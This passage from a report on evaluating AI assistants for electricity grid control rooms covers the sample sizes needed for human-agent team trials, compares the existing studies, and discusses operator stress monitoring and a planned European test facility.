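Showing that an assistant helps operators takes much less testing than showing that operators improve on the agent. In the invented example, operators alone resolve 80% of scenarios and the best team resolves 94%. By a standard calculation, about 87 attempts in each condition would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. With eight operators and ten minutes per attempt, as in the ACAT trial, each operator would spend just under two hours on each condition.

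The difference between the best team and the agent is only 4 percentage points. The agent can run thousands of scenarios on its own, so the researchers would know its 90% success rate almost exactly. They would still need about 390 attempts by teams to detect the difference, or about eight hours from each of the eight operators. Repeated attempts by the same person are not fully independent, so the real requirement would be higher in both cases.

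TenneT's eight senior operators also have to run the grid, so a trial would probably need to pool operators from several TSOs. Alternatively, it could use trainees and then confirm the main results with a few experienced operators.

Abbas and colleagues hope to replace participants with a "human digital twin", a program that imitates an operator. This would allow thousands of runs. But like the simulated attention in the 2021 competition, the program can reproduce only the kinds of behaviour its developers built into it, and one purpose of a trial is to discover mistakes that nobody expected.

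### The comparisons that exist

No published study has all the parts of such a trial:

| Test | Participants | Person alone | Agent alone | Both together | Planted bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GridOptions, 2025 | 8 grid operators | No | No | Yes | No |
| ACAT, 2022 | 1 research engineer | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Chemical plant, 2024 | 47 students | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| L2RPN competitions | None | No | Yes | No | No |

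The behavioural experiments on evaluative AI did include wrong advice, but they did not involve grid operators. The table does not support a three-way comparison because the tests used different tasks, tools and measures. Although both grid studies adapted the same questionnaire, their trust scores are not comparable, because TenneT's operators mainly gave their views on AI support in general, while the engineer rated ACAT after using it.

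AI4REALNET's planned validation campaigns may fill some of the gaps. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, which covers the project up to September 2025, gives no results from operators. Of the 17 publications that CORDIS lists for the project, only the GridOptions study refers to a test with users in its title.

AI4REALNET has also developed a module that estimates an operator's stress and mental performance from an electrocardiogram, without asking the operator any questions. The project intends to use these estimates to help set how much the system does by itself. This needs careful testing because, in the ACAT trial, the engineer's heartbeat indicated strain but not whether the grid problem or the recommender had caused it. If the assistant is causing the strain, giving it more to do could increase that strain.

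A planned European test facility could host larger trials. According to Enlit World's *How AI can be a trusted ally in Europe's energy transition*, it will combine synthetic grid data with realistic real-time simulation so that operators can stress-test algorithms without risk to a live grid. The facility, which has TenneT as a partner, is also meant to support studies of how people and AI make decisions together in control rooms.
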